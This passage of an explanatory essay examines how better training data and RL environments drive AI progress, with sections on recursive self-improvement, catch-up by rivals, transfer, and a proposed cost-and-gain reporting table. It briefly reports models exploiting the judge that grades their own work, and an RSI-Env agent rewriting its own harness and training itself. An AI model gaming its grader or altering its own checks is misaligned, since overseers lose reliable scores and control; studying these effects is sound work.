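Progress from better pretraining data could stall. The researchers who ran the seven-by-seven experiment note that most of their text collections were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and that selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Very strict selection also leaves so little text that a developer has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less selective collection. They argue that the main source of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic text can't extend the supply. They have no particular reason to think synthetic text can't do this, and their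 experiment didn't test it.

Post-training data are different because developers can commission more. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that it is reasonable to spend about as much on making an environment as on the compute to train on it, which he puts at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. On this view, environment budgets can grow with compute budgets, limited by money, skilled people and time. A forecaster who believes data drove past gains should therefore ask how fast data production can grow within those limits.

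Greenblatt mainly disputes the idea that capabilities would jump once developers replaced their poor environments with good ones. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend included their effect, and further improvement would be needed just to stay on it. Moving effort into environments would also take it from other work that was probably almost as useful.

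This is a good reason not to add gains from better data to a trend that already includes such gains, but it doesn't show that the trend will continue. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and its published figures don't show how much of the acceleration came from better environments. Greenblatt had also allowed for a breakthrough in building environments, though he considered it unlikely.

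### Could automated research speed itself up?

If AI systems do more of the research, better AI could lead to faster research, which would lead to still better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the condition for this loop to accelerate without more human labor or compute:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,K}\,\varepsilon_{K,A}>1$$

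Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ is the rate at which it improves, and $K$ is the capability of the models. Each $\varepsilon$ is the percentage change in its first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The second measures the feedback loop in which more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and those models then improve the algorithms faster.

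In Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, data are a separate input to capability, and a shortage of good data would weaken the link from algorithms to capability. Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 1%, and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%. The sum is then 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and progress accelerates. If scarce data cut the 0.8% to 0.4%, the sum falls to 0.8 and progress slows. They also cite the opposite view, that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

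The way researchers count data can decide which side of the threshold an estimate falls on. Ho describes the returns to research with a number $r$: doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by $2^r$, and acceleration requires $r$ above 1. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Suppose one of them is 1.5, based on software progress of 10× per year. If a factor of 5 came from data that developers bought from outside experts, research effort explains only the remaining factor of 2, and

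$$r=1.5\times\frac{\log 2}{\log 10}\approx0.45$$

If the same factor of 5 came from filters and synthetic-data methods that the researchers invented, it belongs in the estimate and $r$ stays at 1.5. For this purpose, better data counts as algorithmic progress if AI systems could do the work that produced it.

Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in pretraining text look like work that automated researchers could do. They could train small models on different selections of text, compare the results and keep the best selection. This kind of progress could therefore speed up a great deal. Progress that depends on data written by doctors or lawyers would speed up less, unless models learned to replace those experts.

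Ho notes that some algorithms, such as the Transformer, bring larger gains at larger scale, so progress that depends on them needs more training compute. Better data may not have this limitation, and he suggests that better RL environments alone might be enough for runaway progress. He doesn't know how far this could go, and he points out that the value of better data could depend on scale too. Studying the evidence made him think a runaway acceleration was less likely than he had thought before, though still possible.

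In 2025, Greenblatt thought that models would struggle to build good environments mostly by themselves. He guessed that engineers needed a few days to build a new kind of environment and that models would be ready in about three years. He expected the models' contribution to grow gradually.

A case study in *RSI-Env* (November 2026) gives a small example of part of the loop working. An agent first rewrote its own harness, which raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, and the score rose to 88.0%. Such a small set can't have taught the model many facts, so it probably changed how the model looked for or gave its answers. *RSI-Env* also reports that gains on the target test sometimes came with losses elsewhere, and that stronger models were not consistently better at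 improving another system. The last finding is evidence against a strong loop, which depends on more capable models being better at research.

Automatic data production also needs a way to tell good data from bad. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that training on a model's own output works in areas such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but gives worse results where nothing can check them. Models that judge their own work learn to exploit the judge. If past gains came from data with reliable graders, automation could quickly extend those gains in areas that have such graders but do little elsewhere.

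Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop isn't yet strong enough. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since the launch of coding agents, though they think the figure has been rising. Both numbers are uncertain, and a better account of spending on data would help make them more precise.

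### How quickly can rivals catch up?

An algorithm is easy to copy once someone explains it, and a dataset is even easier to copy, but only with access to the files. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data because they fear that competitors will displace them. They write about consumer data, but the incentive to hoard is at least as strong for a laboratory that has paid for thousands of private environments.

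Suppose a leading developer's recipe has a compute multiplier of 10, with a factor of 5 from data and 2 from the algorithm. A rival that learns the algorithm from a paper but can't get the data needs five times the leader's compute to match it. If the leader had published the data and kept the algorithm secret, the rival would need only twice as much. Byrnes similarly writes that better data raise training efficiency, at least for the companies that own them. An industry-wide rate of software progress can therefore overstate how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls for everyone.

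Data can spread in other ways. Sellers can offer the same environments to several laboratories, and a rival can train on the leader's answers, a practice called distillation, without seeing the leader's training set. Ho thinks distillation may help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute. But if software improves severalfold each year, some of that catching up would be expected anyway. Ho also mentions an argument by the researcher Nathan Lambert that distillation doesn't fully explain the performance of Chinese models.

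Distillation doesn't give a rival the graders that trained the leader's model, so a rival that wants to surpass the leader needs its own environments. When the leader's gains come from private data, followers are therefore likely to match most of its present abilities fairly quickly and take longer to reach the next set.

### How general is the gain?

Developers usually choose training data to improve particular skills. If a developer buys 10,000 spreadsheet tasks and its model improves on a spreadsheet benchmark, the model may be no better at law. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving code to meet a fixed measure, from broad ones that matter across the economy. Progress could speed up in the narrow capabilities but not the broad ones.

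Whether a gain came from data or from an algorithm is only a rough guide to how widely it applies. Training on a large, varied set of environments may teach a model to check its work in any subject, while an algorithm tuned on school mathematics may help with nothing else. Testing the model on tasks that weren't used to choose the data is a better guide.

Developers spend billions on expert-written examples and custom environments. Millidge argues that if models need people to cover each skill in such detail, they still lack the general ability to learn that he would expect of human-level AI. Covering all human work this way would be slow and very expensive. The importance of data therefore made him expect human-level AI somewhat later.

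A reader replied that the process might transform the economy anyway. Companies can find a valuable skill that models lack, build training material for it, add that material to the next training run, and repeat. The reader suggested that this might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models still learned less efficiently than people. The reader wasn't sure which of the two views was closer to the truth. Models also improve at some tasks that no one trained them on, such as playing Pokémon, and they increasingly help write the software for the process itself.

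The two views differ mainly on transfer. If training on one skill doesn't help with the next, covering a thousand skills takes a thousand times as much work as covering one. If each skill makes later ones easier to teach, the total could be far smaller, and Millidge's argument for longer timelines is much weaker. The acceleration METR measured is some evidence against slow progress, but it was on well-specified tasks, where good graders are easiest to build, so it is weaker evidence about work whose quality is hard to check.

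A developer could measure transfer by adding environments for one occupation at a time and recording how many it takes to reach the same score in each new occupation. If that number fell as occupations were added, it would be good evidence that data-driven progress can become general.

### What a developer could report

No single label suits all four purposes, so it would be more useful for developers to report the effects of data and algorithms separately and let readers combine them. The example below compares a named old recipe with a new one. On a group of tests, the old recipe scores 40%, the new algorithm with the old data scores 44%, the old algorithm with the new data scores 50%, and the full new recipe scores 57%. The multipliers show how much less compute each version needs to reach 40%.

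| Item | Change in score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 17 pp | 12 |
| Gain with the old data (new algorithm only) | 4 pp | 2 |
| Gain with the old algorithm (new data only) | 10 pp | 4 |
| Interaction | 3 pp | 1.5 |
| Cost of the new data | $6 million, including 20,000 hours of expert work | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate traces, reported separately |

For the multipliers, the interaction is a ratio instead of a difference:

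$$\frac{M_{\text{both}}}{M_{\text{data}}\times M_{\text{algorithm}}}=\frac{12}{4\times2}=1.5$$

A ratio above 1 means the savings reinforce each other, and a ratio below 1 means they overlap. A developer that publishes the interaction on its own line doesn't have to decide which change deserves credit for it.

The report should name and date the old recipe, because the measured rate of progress can depend on the reference model, as Gundlach and colleagues found. A developer that compares each release only with the one before should therefore also keep one older recipe as a fixed reference. The report should also give the compute used for the comparison, the number of training seeds, the tuning allowed for each version, and the borderline items, such as adaptive filters, that the developer counted as part of the algorithm.

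Most developers wouldn't have enough compute to run this comparison at full scale. Running four versions with three seeds each, at 4,000 GPU-hours per run, would take 48,000 GPU-hours, nearly half as much as a final run of 100,000. Repeating one seed of each version at 16,000 GPU-hours would show whether the split changes with scale, but would add another 64,000. A smaller team could run only the 48,000-hour comparison and say so.

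National statistics offer a precedent for the cost line. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) describes how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis plans to count as investment the data that organizations make for their own use, following a 2025 revision of the international accounting standard. Such data rarely have a market price, so the bureau adds up the cost of making them, starting with the share of employees' time spent on them and then adding the other production costs.

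The bureau also tries to avoid counting the same work twice. If people in an occupation appear to spend 40% of their time on data, but 20% of them mainly do research and development, it reduces the 40% to 32%. An AI developer has the same problem when an engineer writes both graders and training code, and could split that engineer's salary between the two according to the time spent on each. The official categories would not fit perfectly, because the official definition of data covers records of observable phenomena, and a synthetic puzzle with a grading program is partly software.

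The cost line should separate purchases, expert hours and compute, because a rival or an AI system might be able to replace one but not the others. It should also say whether the data are public, available for sale or exclusive. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of research spending that goes to people, data, experimental compute, and the use of models for research. A company that won't disclose its costs might still publish these shares, because they reveal less than a full budget.

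The developer should fill in the table twice, once for the tests the data were meant to improve and once for tests chosen by someone else, to show how general the gain is. If a version can't run, the developer should leave its entry blank and note the reason beside it. An RL algorithm, for instance, can't train on old example answers that have no grader. Entering a gain of zero would make the new algorithm look useless without new data, when nobody had tested that combination.
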